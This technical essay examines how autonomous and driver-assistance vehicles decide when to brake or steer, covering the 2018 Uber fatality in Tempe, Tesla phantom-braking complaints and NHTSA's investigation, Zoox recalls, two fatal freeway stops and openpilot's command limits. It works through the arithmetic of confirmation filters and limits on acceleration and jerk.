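| 1.5 | 19.6 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Steer round her to the right |
| 1.2 | 19.3 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Steering round her no longer possible; one-second hold on braking begins |
| 0.2 | 18.1 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Hold ends; sound an alert and slow gradually |
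| 0.02 | 17.4 | | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

### How a new label erased her movement

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history, the list of places where the car had already seen it, and from a goal that depended on its label. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally be expected to continue along that lane. When the label changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software assumed they would stay where they were and ignored them unless they were already in the car's way.

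Each time the label changed, the software therefore treated the walking woman as a stationary object. When a label lasted a little longer, the software built up a short history of her movement again, but it then expected a vehicle or bicycle in the left lane to keep following that lane. It never predicted that she would cross the road. Labelling her a pedestrian would not automatically have solved this, because the software did not assign a goal of crossing to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. However, if it had labelled her a pedestrian continuously, it could have predicted from her measured speed that she would cross.

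A straight line through the pedestrian's positions would have been enough to predict that she would enter the car's path. The NTSB puts her about 3 metres from the median kerb at first detection and just inside the left lane 1.7 seconds later, which by the lane widths is about 6 metres from the kerb. Her speed was therefore roughly 1.8 m/s. After another 3.9 seconds at that speed, she would be about 13 metres from the kerb, within the car's lane, which ran from about 10 to 14 metres. When she was just inside the left lane, the car was still 74 metres away, so it could have stopped short of her by braking at 2.7 m/s², far more gently than in an emergency stop.

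The NTSB does not explain why the labels changed. One possible cause is a near-tie between labels, since a person pushing a bicycle has features of more than one class. Labels can also change as a sensor detects more of an object. In *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025), a roadside system gave one object several labels in turn while its estimate of the object's size grew. It also labelled a cyclist as a pedestrian for most of the cyclist's track, because cyclists and pedestrians are about equally wide when viewed from straight ahead.

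The unstable part of Uber's system was learned. *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024) notes that the system used machine learning to detect and classify objects and predict their paths. But the rule that a new label cancels the tracking history and the one-second hold were both design decisions. Engineers could have found and changed them without understanding why the classifier kept changing its labels. Every part worked as designed, and the car reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so a watchdog would have had nothing to detect.

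### Action suppression

Uber called the delay in braking "action suppression." The delay began when avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing deceleration faster than 5 m/s³ (a jerk limit). For one second, the software withheld braking while it verified the hazard and looked for another path, or while the human operator took over.

Uber told the NTSB that it had adopted the hold because false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, as quoted by the public broadcaster KQED, Uber said it disabled emergency braking "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". Uber had reason to worry about its cars being hit from behind. In the 18 months before the crash, its vehicles were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended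 the test car. The NTSB does not say how many followed unnecessary braking.

As a safety pattern, action suppression is a confirmation filter, which acts on an alarm only if the alarm persists. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned action may be technically reasonable in a system under development. The safety engineer Peter Ladkin made a similar point in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, part of the mailing-list exchange that includes Driscoll (2019). He argued that frequent emergency manoeuvres where a human driver would see no emergency are likely to cause collisions, especially from behind.

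Uber's version had two further weaknesses. The operator was the fallback during the one-second hold, but the car gave no alert when the hold began. After the hold, the car would brake fully only if braking within the same two limits could still prevent the collision. The hold had started because those limits were too low, and another second of driving towards the hazard would increase the braking needed. The car could therefore brake fully only if the other road user had moved away or the first estimate had been wrong. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It was not designed to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe.

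### What the second cost

The recorded speeds imply that the car was 22.3 metres from the point of impact when the hold began and covered 18.7 metres during it. Stopping in time would have required a steady deceleration of 8.4 m/s² from the start of the hold. By the end, it would have required 46 m/s², about five times what the road surface allowed.

A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v slows to √(v² − 2ad) after a distance d. Braking at 7 m/s² from the start of the hold would have slowed the car to √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3), or about 8 m/s, instead of the actual 17.4. The car would have hit her with about a fifth of the energy. It would also have arrived 0.4 seconds later, which might have given her time to get partly or wholly clear.

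The calculation assumes that the brakes reach full force at once, but Uber's system limited jerk to 5 m/s³, so deceleration would take 1.4 seconds to build from zero to 7 m/s². The next table includes this gradual build-up, starting from about 1 m/s² because the car was already slowing for the turn. Every row assumes that the pedestrian stays at the point of impact.

| Braking from 1.2 s before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
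|---|---|
| What happened | 17.4 m/s |
| Up to 7 m/s², with Uber's jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | about 14 m/s |
| Up to 7 m/s², with a jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | about 10 m/s |
| 7 m/s² at once | about 8 m/s |
| 9 m/s² at once, the limit police measured for this car and road | stops about 1.6 m short |

Removing the hold alone would thus have lowered the impact speed by only about 3 m/s. Also lifting the jerk limit, another protection against violent manoeuvres, would have lowered it by about 6 m/s more. The UT Radionavigation Lab's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn't Set to Stop* gives an early estimate that the car could have slowed to 24 mph (10.7 m/s) in the 1.3 seconds then thought available. The car would still have been a few metres from the pedestrian at that point, so this is not an estimate of impact speed.

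A one-second wait increases the braking needed much less when the car is farther away. With 74 metres left, it would have raised the deceleration needed to stop from 2.7 to 3.7 m/s², which is still moderate braking. Because the software discarded the tracking history, it began its wait only when the car was too close to delay braking safely.

### The missing layers and Uber's changes

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber's software switched off whenever the software was driving. According to Uber and Volvo, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Ladkin considered switching off the Volvo system defensible, because engineers who leave two such systems running have to analyse every interaction between them. But the car then lost anything the Volvo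 system did better than Uber's.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, avoiding the collision in 17 cases and reducing the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also sent a standard XC90 towards a moving dummy with a bicycle, and the car either avoided it or slowed significantly. This supports the simulation, though the result is less precise.

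The last layer was the operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone. The operator looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash, and for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads that evening. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond. Uber had stopped putting two people in each car the previous autumn. It also rarely reviewed video from the cameras facing its operators.

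The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It said Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and a lack of measures against their growing complacency, all of which it traced to a weak safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Its findings describe the lost tracking history and a design that ruled out braking when a crash was unavoidable as risks that Uber had failed to manage or had increased.

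Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with software that kept an object's tracking history when its label changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber had shortened action suppression in stages and then removed it. The car now braked hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe, and Uber had raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. Volvo's system now stayed on, and each car again carried two people.

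In Uber's own simulation of the crash with software from September 2018, the car recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The simulation tested many changes at once, and the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes some of them as already planned before the crash. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms without the one-second hold, but that result comes from a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, so it is weak evidence for roads like the one in Tempe.

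### The arithmetic of confirmation

Suppose an emergency brake raises a false alarm in any given frame with probability p. If errors in different frames are independent and the brake requires k frames in a row to agree, the probability falls to p^k. With p at 1% and k at 3, that is one in a million. At ten frames a second, waiting for two more frames after the first delays braking by only 0.2 seconds, or about 4 metres at the Tempe car's speed.

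However, this calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety case for perception, gives an example in which a sensor repeatedly misplaces an oncoming car. If rain causes the errors, they can count as independent. If the car's reflective surface causes them, the same error recurs from frame to frame. Let r be the chance that a false alarm in one frame continues into the next. The probability of k false alarms in a row is p × r^(k−1). If r is 0.9, requiring three frames in a row lowers a 1% false-alarm rate only to 0.81%, with the same delay as before.

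Measurements also suggest that extra frames can add little information. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, trained a monitor to recognise when a lidar detector had missed an object. When set to catch 95% of the frames with a miss, the monitor raised a false alarm in 82.6% of the other frames if it used one frame at a time, and in 77.4% if it used eight frames spanning 3.5 seconds. This does not test p^k directly, because the monitor learns from the whole sequence instead of requiring the frames to agree, but eight independent frames should have reduced false alarms far more.

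Confirmation also delays the response to real hazards, and by more than the nominal k frames if detection is intermittent. If a detector finds a real pedestrian in 90% of frames, independently, three detections in a row take 3.7 frames on average. Eleven in a row, equivalent to a one-second wait, take about 22 frames, because every miss restarts the count. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano, 2026) describes a brake with this property. It needs at least six measurements of an obstacle, taken at ten per second, to estimate how fast the gap is closing. It starts again after a single missed detection, so, like Uber's software, it can lose its record of an obstacle it has been following.

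The length of the detection gaps therefore matters as well as the average detection rate. In the simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car following another avoided more collisions as its detection rate rose to about 75%, but higher rates brought no further benefit. The length of the gaps had a much stronger effect. Many trackers bridge short gaps by keeping an object in memory. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a tracker that drops a stopped car from memory after nine consecutive misses. In its scenario, five more misses lead to a crash.

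### Steadier labels or quicker, gentler responses

Designers can also filter the labels themselves, much as MomAD carries over its previous plan. The traffic-sign reader in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) stores the last five classifications of each sign, locks a label once they agree with enough confidence, and changes it only after sufficient contrary evidence. The filter in *WASABI* (2026), a system for mapping lanes, withholds a newly seen lane until it has matched that lane three times in a row. *WASABI* reports that this lowers the detection score slightly, from 0.422 to 0.412. The delay is acceptable for a lane marking, which will still be there in the next frame, but a person stepping off a kerb leaves the car less time to respond.

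Steady labels would have preserved the woman's tracking history in Tempe, but a label can be steady and still wrong. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022), which uses the crash as a motivating example, proposes that a system should label a new object within a second and then never change the label. A system that called her a vehicle throughout would meet this requirement. A looser version, which requires the right label in at least four of every five frames, would catch that error, but only in testing, because nobody knows the right label on the road.

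A safer design makes the car's response depend less on the label. Driscoll argued that a car needs only two classes, things it must not hit and things it may, such as blown snow or a plastic bag. Even that distinction is sometimes hard, but it doesn't require the car to tell a cyclist from a pedestrian. Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026), in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, apply a similar idea in a separate lidar-based emergency brake. It monitors the strip of road that the car's body is about to pass over. It normally brakes only if it keeps predicting a collision over several scans, but it brakes immediately if an object is already close and blocks enough of the strip.

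A car can also slow down while it waits. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022) argues that this would probably have been safe in Tempe, because no other cars were on the road. Braking at only 2 m/s² from 74 metres away would have halved the car's speed by the crossing point and delayed its arrival by a second, during which the woman would have walked nearly 2 metres further. *Vision Zero* (2019) argues for earlier braking in general. Conventional emergency brakes act late and violently, so manufacturers tune them to produce almost no false alarms and accept more missed hazards. A system that brakes earlier, with a limit on jerk, surprises the driver behind less and can react to weaker evidence. In Tempe, the jerk limit was a serious problem at 22 metres but would have been harmless at 74.

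Even so, every extra intervention risks the opposite error, braking without apparent cause, which Tesla drivers later reported. In simulations by Hiratsuka and colleagues, adding their emergency brake to a learned planner reduced the average number of scenes with an at-fault collision from 34 to 11 out of 150, but in the first set of runs, the number in which another vehicle hit the car from behind rose from 15 to 25. To prevent false alarms, they had already narrowed the strip of road that the brake monitors. In six of the 12 at-fault collisions that remained in the first set, the obstacle entered the strip too late or not at all.

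## Unexplained braking in Tesla cars, 2021 to 2026

From late 2021, a growing number of Tesla owners complained that their cars had braked sharply on a clear highway, which drivers call phantom braking. On 16 February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened investigation PE22002 into the 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), NHTSA's opening notice, lists 354 complaints from the previous nine months and puts the number of cars at about 416,000. Owners described braking that came "without warning, at random, and often repeatedly in a single drive cycle".

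The investigation covered three driver-assistance functions. Traffic-aware cruise control sets the car's speed, Autopilot also steers within the lane, and Full Self-Driving (FSD) also follows a route and handles junctions. The driver must supervise all three. The cars have a separate automatic emergency brake, which gives audible and visual warnings when it acts.

NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to take any action. The decision became public on 2 July, when Reuters published *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). NHTSA's closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), records 1,182 complaints made to the agency and 25,731 reports from Tesla, but no crashes, injuries or deaths.

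Owners typically reported that their cars lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road, and that no vehicle ahead could explain the braking. They usually pressed the accelerator to override it, and the cars neither left their lane nor came to a complete stop. NHTSA closed the case because of these facts, the absence of collisions and what it called "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". It also noted that new reports had become rare, with 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in 2026 before the closure. It added that closing the case did not mean it had found the cars free of safety defects.

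The reported slowdowns range from mild to violent. Losing 10 mph in three seconds is a deceleration of 1.5 m/s², about what a driver might use approaching a red light. Losing 20 mph in one second is 8.9 m/s², close to the hardest a car can brake on a dry road. For the vehicle behind, the total loss of speed matters most. If the following driver copies the braking after a reaction time t, the gap shrinks by Δv × t, where Δv is the speed lost. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, a loss of 20 mph (8.9 m/s) shortens the gap by 13 metres, and a complete stop from 30 m/s shortens it by 45 metres. A vehicle following one second behind at 30 m/s has a gap of 30 metres, which is enough for the 20 mph loss but not for the complete stop.

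Safety therefore depended heavily on drivers pressing the accelerator to end the braking before the car lost much speed, and a driverless car has nobody on board to do this.

### What the complaints establish

Complaint counts depend on publicity as well as on braking. NHTSA observed that complaints rose around a related recall, the opening of the investigation and media coverage. That coverage included The Washington Post's *Tesla drivers report a surge in ‘phantom braking’* (2022), which described cars braking for oncoming traffic on two-lane roads. By 4 May 2022, when NHTSA (2022) sent Tesla its first detailed questions, the agency had 758 complaints, more than twice as many as when the investigation opened eleven weeks earlier. The starting figure is uncertain because the closing document gives 314 complaints for the day the investigation opened, 40 fewer than the opening notice.

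Without duplicates, the two sources total 25,900 reports, so about 1,000 of the 1,182 people who complained to the agency had apparently complained to Tesla too. This total counts reports rather than incidents, because NHTSA had told Tesla to count several reports of the same incident separately. The closing document also lists 3,547 distinct vehicle identification numbers but doesn't explain which reports they cover. If they cover all the reports, the listed cars average about seven reports each, and only one car in 200 has any.

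One complaint can represent hundreds of events. An owner quoted in VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11467841* reported that the car braked two to five times per 30 miles on every highway drive for about six months. At that rate, a car would brake about 330 to 830 times over 5,000 miles. Complaint counts show that many owners described the same behaviour, but they don't measure how often it happened per mile.

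The absence of crashes is better evidence, but the 25,900 reports are not a random sample of phantom brakings. After a rear-end collision, the driver behind usually gets the blame, so the Tesla's owner may have no reason to report the braking as a defect. If the sample were random, finding no crash among the reports would imply, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one phantom braking in about 8,600 led to a crash.

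### Causes, known and suspected

NHTSA did not name a cause, though it noted that some patterns in Tesla's data "aligned with" the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. A link is plausible because radar measures distance and speed directly and gets no echo from a shadow, while a camera-only system has to infer distance and speed from images. However, the agency published no comparison of similar cars with and without radar.

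The owner who counted brakings per 30 miles thought that oncoming lorries triggered some of them and distant mesas triggered others, but saw no trigger for the rest. Another owner, quoted in VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11604996*, reported braking at two particular junctions. Braking that recurs in the same place suggests that something in the scene triggers it, since a stray particle would not strike at the same junction twice. In both cases Tesla checked the car remotely and found nothing wrong. It told the second owner that the system might sometimes "brake when not required". A diagnostic check looks for malfunctions, so it will normally find nothing if every part works as built but the system misjudges certain scenes.

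Tesla released two firmware updates targeting unexpected braking in February and March 2022. Complaints kept rising until at least May, although many of the later ones may describe earlier events. Complaints had almost stopped by 2024. The updates may well have helped, but publicity also faded during those two years, Tesla replaced the software again, and some owners probably gave up reporting. NHTSA published no rate of braking per mile before and after the updates, which would have distinguished between these explanations.

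Better measurements exist. In *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), NHTSA asked Tesla for the speed, duration and peak deceleration in 148 recorded clips already identified as "false positive slowdowns". It also asked what target, if any, the car had detected in each reported incident. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked to keep the marked parts of its answer secret "in perpetuity", arguing that competitors could learn from them. The closing document gives no figures from the clips.

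Engineers can learn much more about braking faults when they can reproduce them, as an earlier Tesla fault shows. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021), the company sent new firmware to drivers testing FSD on 23 October 2021. When a car woke from standby, two of its chips could lose their connection, which made the video-processing neural networks on one of them run irregularly. The networks sometimes gave other vehicles a negative velocity, presumably meaning they were moving towards the car, and this triggered the emergency brake. Reports arrived the next morning. By that evening, engineers could reproduce the fault at will and had found its cause, and they began sending out a correction the following day. The recall covered 11,704 cars, and Tesla knew of no crashes.

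This was a conventional software fault that affected braking through a learned component. A watchdog might have caught it, because the networks' timing had changed. Tesla's emergency measures included switching off automatic emergency braking on affected cars, which reduced the risk of needless braking but increased the risk that a car would not brake for a real hazard.

The recall report also confirms that neural networks supplied information to the emergency brake. For the cruise-control braking in PE22002, NHTSA did not identify the component responsible or say whether it was learned. A learned detector may have reported an obstacle to ordinary control code, much as a learned classifier produced the unstable labels in Tempe. Alternatively, a learned planner may have commanded the braking. Without the logs, outsiders cannot tell which happened, or whether a particular event was a flip.

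### Why few checks block braking

A needless stop in the car's own lane passes the usual output checks, and stopping is also the usual fallback. To block such a stop, a checker would need good evidence that the road ahead is clear. That is harder to get than evidence of an obstacle, because one reliable detection proves an obstacle is there, but the sensors may detect nothing even when the road is blocked.

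Adding a second emergency brake illustrates the conflict. Suppose each brake misses 1% of hazards and activates in 0.1% of harmless situations, and that their errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Real hazards missed | Harmless situations with braking |
|---|---|---|
| One brake | 1% | 0.1% |
| Either brake can act alone | 0.01% | about 0.2% |
| Both brakes must agree | about 2% | 0.0001% |

Designers normally let either of two braking systems slow the car on its own, because failing to brake for a pedestrian is worse than startling the driver behind. Tesla's cars followed this design, with cruise control and the emergency brake each able to slow the car. During phantom braking, the emergency brake did not signal an imminent collision, but the absence of a signal did not release the brakes. Using that absence to override cruise control would have been unsafe. The emergency brake acts late,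 so when cruise control slows early for a real hazard, it is often the only system responding.

The preference for braking can be written as a threshold on p, the probability that a hazard is real. Let M be the harm from failing to brake for a real hazard and N the harm from braking needlessly. Braking has the lower expected harm when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × N, or when p is above N / (M + N). If missing a hazard is 99 times as harmful as stopping needlessly, the car should brake whenever p exceeds 1%. In cases just above that threshold, about 99 brakings in 100 will be needless, even though the system is working as its designers intended.

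However, N is small on an empty road and large when a lorry is following one second behind. If M is only nine times N with the lorry there, the threshold rises to 10%. A system that ignores traffic behind it will use the same threshold in both situations. The strength of braking also matters, because a mild slowdown closes the gap to the follower much less than a full stop does and still gives the system time to look again. Uber's one-second delay in Tempe reduced needless braking but did not gain that time, because the car kept its speed while it waited.

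In its first questions to Tesla, NHTSA defined the alleged defect to include both unnecessary braking and missed emergency braking, and asked how Tesla had tested its cars against shadows, glare on the horizon, metal bridges, oncoming traffic and large trucks. The definition in its second request, in 2024, no longer included missed braking. A manufacturer can easily reduce phantom braking by making its system less sensitive, so a fall in complaints is reassuring only if missed hazards have not increased. The closing document does not address whether they did.

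### Zoox's recall

Needless braking by test cars from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, did cause injuries. On 24 April 2024 in Las Vegas, a Zoox car braked too hard for a cyclist to one side, and a motorcyclist who was accelerating, apparently to overtake, ran into the back of it. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up fast behind another Zoox car and crossed from its left to its right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the car. Both cars had safety drivers, according to the chronology Zoox later gave regulators.

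In San Francisco, the supposed threat came from behind, so braking could only make a collision more likely. A rule that treats all braking as safe would have allowed the car to brake.

NHTSA opened an investigation of Zoox in May 2024 and obtained records of hard braking commanded by the company's software, selected by thresholds such as the rate of deceleration. According to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), the agency concluded from these records that the cars had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. One of the four did not have to be reported under the federal crash-reporting order. The search covered a fleet of only 258 vehicles, but it could find events that no owner would have thought to report.

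Zoox filed a recall in March 2025 over cars that could brake too hard when their light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk, or when a cyclist or motorcyclist was rapidly approaching from behind (Shepardson and Sophia, 2025, *Amazon's Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue*). Zoox had already updated its test cars in July 2024 and its driverless robotaxis in November. It told NHTSA that neither problem had recurred since April, and that in its preliminary view neither was a defect, because such situations were rare and the consequences minor. It still filed the recall, citing transparency and the agency's position.

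These descriptions are precise enough for an engineer to recreate each situation in simulation and compare the old software with the new. They do not explain why the software misjudged the cyclist or the motorcyclist, and neither Zoox nor NHTSA said whether the component responsible was learned. The Las Vegas case may not have been a flip, because a cyclist beside a crosswalk is relevant to a car about to move off. The error was in how strongly the car reacted.

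Zoox soon had to correct the opposite error. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025), filed after a crash that April, describes software that was too confident in its prediction of another road user's movement and could fail to avoid a collision. No published source connects the two corrections, but together they illustrate why a developer needs to measure both errors after every update.

Four collisions among 258 Zoox vehicles and none among 695,000 Teslas do not show that Zoox's braking was more dangerous, because NHTSA gathered the evidence differently. It searched Zoox's records for hard braking in test cars, while much of its evidence on Tesla came from owners who had chosen to complain.

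### Two stops on freeways

In October 2025, two Tesla drivers died after their cars stopped in a freeway lane. The first crash happened at about 9:25 pm on 6 October, on Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida. A lorry tried to avoid a stationary 2020 Model 3 in the centre lane, clipped it and pushed it into a second lorry. The Florida Highway Patrol could not explain why the car had stopped. Shortly after 3 am on 31 October, a Ford F-350 pickup hit the back of another stationary 2020 Model 3 on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona.

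The news site Electrek connected both crashes to reports that Tesla had filed with NHTSA. Manufacturers must report certain crashes if a driver-assistance system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* matches the Florida crash to a report by city, month, model and time, and the time in the report is within minutes of the police account. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) describes the Arizona filing. In both reports, Tesla marked the system "Verified Engaged", the car's movement "Stopped" and its speed 0 mph. The Arizona report also lists clear weather and normal road conditions.

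Tesla blacked out the description of each crash, the software version, and the field that records whether the system was designed for that road, so the public cannot tell whether Autopilot or FSD was on. The filings also leave out how long the cars had been stopped, so a car stopped for ten seconds and one stopped for ten minutes could have the same entries.

Electrek considers phantom braking the obvious explanation and cites footage of an eight-car pile-up that it attributes to the same problem, but it says a medical emergency is also possible. PE22002 covered only the 2021 and 2022 model years, so it included neither car. These cars also stopped, whereas those in the investigation's complaints kept moving, and their drivers typically overrode the braking with the accelerator.

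The cars may also have stopped deliberately. According to the manual for Tesla's Model S, if a driver keeps ignoring warnings to pay attention, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its warning flashers and slows to a complete stop. A journalist for Gizmodo Australia tested on video whether the car pulls over to the roadside first, as many owners believe, and called this a myth. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* suggests that the drivers may have fallen asleep or become ill, which would fit the late hours.

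The Next Web's *Tesla’s driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* complicates this explanation by describing FSD as disengaging before it makes such a stop. It is unclear whether Tesla would then record the system as engaged. The explanations could also apply together, since a sleeping driver would not press the accelerator to end a phantom braking event. The complete stops make an unresponsive driver somewhat more likely, whatever first slowed the cars, but this inference rests on very little evidence.

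If the cars stopped by design, the system was carrying out its fallback, which left them where other drivers did not expect a stationary vehicle. At 65 mph (29 m/s), a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 104 metres to stop, and a loaded lorry needs more. Driver assistance in the following vehicle may not prevent a collision. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers two fatal crashes in which Fords with such a system engaged hit stationary vehicles at highway speed.

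Tesla's logs could probably show whether a stop was deliberate or phantom braking. In a deliberate stop, the car should slow gradually with its flashers on, after a series of unanswered warnings. Phantom braking should begin abruptly, without those warnings, and the logs may include a detected object that the video does not show. Such records can overturn first impressions. Condon (2026), in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room*, reported that when a Tesla ran into a house in Texas and killed a woman, federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator to full speed.

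Tesla has the event-recorder and telematics data for both freeway crashes but has not published them, and it did not answer Gizmodo's questions before the publication of *Another Tesla on Autopilot Stopped on Freeway, Driver Died*. When The Next Web reported on the crashes at the start of September 2026, nobody outside the company could say which system had been running. In a June letter to NHTSA published by Senator Markey's office (2026), senators had already complained of "dangerous gaps" in the agency's data on automated vehicles, and NHTSA is investigating how Tesla reports crashes. Courts may obtain more information. Gizmodo reports that a judge in an Australian case about phantom braking has suggested sending an independent auditor to examine Tesla's internal engineering systems.

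## Limits on steering and braking commands: openpilot

Most of the Tesla owners who complained of phantom braking could end it by pressing the accelerator. Developers can give drivers time to step in by limiting how hard and how suddenly the software may steer or brake. These limits apply to every command, so they work even when nobody can explain why a planner changed its decision.

The American company comma.ai relies on limits on steering and braking commands for openpilot, its open-source driver-assistance software. The company sells a device with cameras and a computer that owners mount on the windscreen and plug into the car's wiring. According to the company's home page, *make driving chill*, the device works with more than 350 car models, and over 30,000 cars have one. The software steers and, on some cars, accelerates and brakes. The driver must supervise it at all times.

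An end-to-end model steers the car. *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* (2026) describes two neural networks that run in sequence. The first extracts features from the camera images, and the second uses the last two seconds of features to output a desired curvature (how tightly the car should turn) and a desired acceleration. Conventional code converts these into commands for the car 100 times a second. In one of openpilot's two driving modes, conventional code still controls the distance to the vehicle ahead.

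openpilot's driving model can change its decisions without apparent cause. In *Limitations*, comma warns drivers that "unexpected steering may occur" and that the car may brake when there is no need. The company has also reported unprompted turns, mostly at low speeds, which became significantly rarer with a new model.

### The safety code between the model and the car

The model's commands reach the car only through the panda, a separate microcontroller that runs its own code. According to *opendbc*, the guide to comma's car-control software, the panda starts in a silent mode and sends nothing to the car. comma's *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* says the panda starts passing control commands when the driver turns on cruise control. It must stop at once when the driver presses the brake pedal or cancels cruise control. It also has an ordinary watchdog, which silences it if the main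 computer stops sending a regular signal.

Under an older version of the rules, *openpilot Safety*, pressing either pedal returned full control to the driver. Drivers can now press the accelerator without switching openpilot off. The panda then blocks openpilot's acceleration and braking, so the driver can still end a needless slowdown by pressing the accelerator.

While openpilot is on, the panda checks openpilot's commands against limits for the type of car. In 2018, comma set these limits at 2 m/s² for acceleration and 3.5 m/s² for braking, and its later code for Toyotas stayed within the same range. Braking also has to build up gradually. *hyundai longitudinal tuning*, written for a modified version of openpilot called sunnypilot, follows ISO 15622, the standard for adaptive cruise control. Above 20 m/s, the standard lets braking increase by at most 2.5 m/s³, so reaching 3.5 m/s² takes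 at least 1.4 seconds.

Steering limits depend on the kind of command a car accepts. For Toyotas that accept a steering torque, openpilot's code has allowed the torque to rise from zero to its maximum in 1 to 1.5 seconds, depending on the model. For Toyotas that accept a steering angle, it has limited how fast the wheel turns into a bend, which keeps lateral (sideways) jerk to about 2 m/s³ at 75 mph.

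The car's own steering unit provides further protection. openpilot sends it only the commands that manufacturers provide for driver assistance, which have built-in torque limits. comma's developers tried bypassing those limits in a Prius on a closed airstrip by making the steering unit treat a high speed as a parking speed, and one of them thought the car was going to flip over.

The individual limits vary, so comma also gives their combined effect in its current documentation, *Safety*. If openpilot steers as hard as the limits allow, the car takes 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways.

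The panda's rules are simple enough to specify fully, so engineers can test its code with methods that do not work for a learned planner. *opendbc* lists automatic checks against MISRA C, a set of rules for safety-related code, and tests for every supported car variant, which together must run every line of the code. comma also adds small errors to the code to check whether its tests detect them, and tries each release in real vehicles. This testing can confirm that the panda blocks a command above the limit, but not that a driver can cope with a command just below it.

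### How far a flip can move the car

Let a(k) be the sideways acceleration that the software requests in command number k, and Δt the time between commands. With a cap A on sideways acceleration and a cap J on lateral jerk, a command passes only if

|a(k)| ≤ A and |a(k) − a(k−1)| ≤ J × Δt.

Neither condition refers to the camera image or the network's scores, so the limits hold whether the flip came from a near-tie, an irrelevant parked car, a bit error in the main computer or a retrained network. comma tells hobbyists that they may replace the model because "none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network".

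As an illustration, take A = 3 m/s² and J = 5 m/s³. The second value is close to the 0.5 g per second (4.9 m/s³) that *Lateral Jerk (LatJ)*, an entry in a catalogue of driving-risk measures, attributes to UN Regulation 79. At 100 commands a second, each command can add at most 0.05 m/s². If the planner switches from "straight on" to "hard left", the car needs 60 commands, or 0.6 seconds, to reach the full 3 m/s². Up to that point, it has moved J × t³ / 6 sideways. After that, the distance in metres is

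0.18 + 0.9 × (t − 0.6) + 1.5 × (t − 0.6)².

| Time since the flip | Sideways movement | Sideways speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 s | 0.18 m | 0.9 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 0.8 m | 2.1 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 2.2 m | 3.6 m/s |

A car 1.9 metres wide, centred in a 3.7-metre lane, has 0.9 metres free on each side. In this example, it reaches the lane line after just over a second and is 1.3 metres into the next lane after 1.5 seconds.

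These caps are slightly stricter than comma's stated result, because the car in the example takes 1.1 seconds to move one metre, not 0.9. Some cars respond more slowly. At the Toyota code's lateral jerk of 2 m/s³, the car would move 0.3 metres in one second and 1.1 metres in 1.5 seconds.

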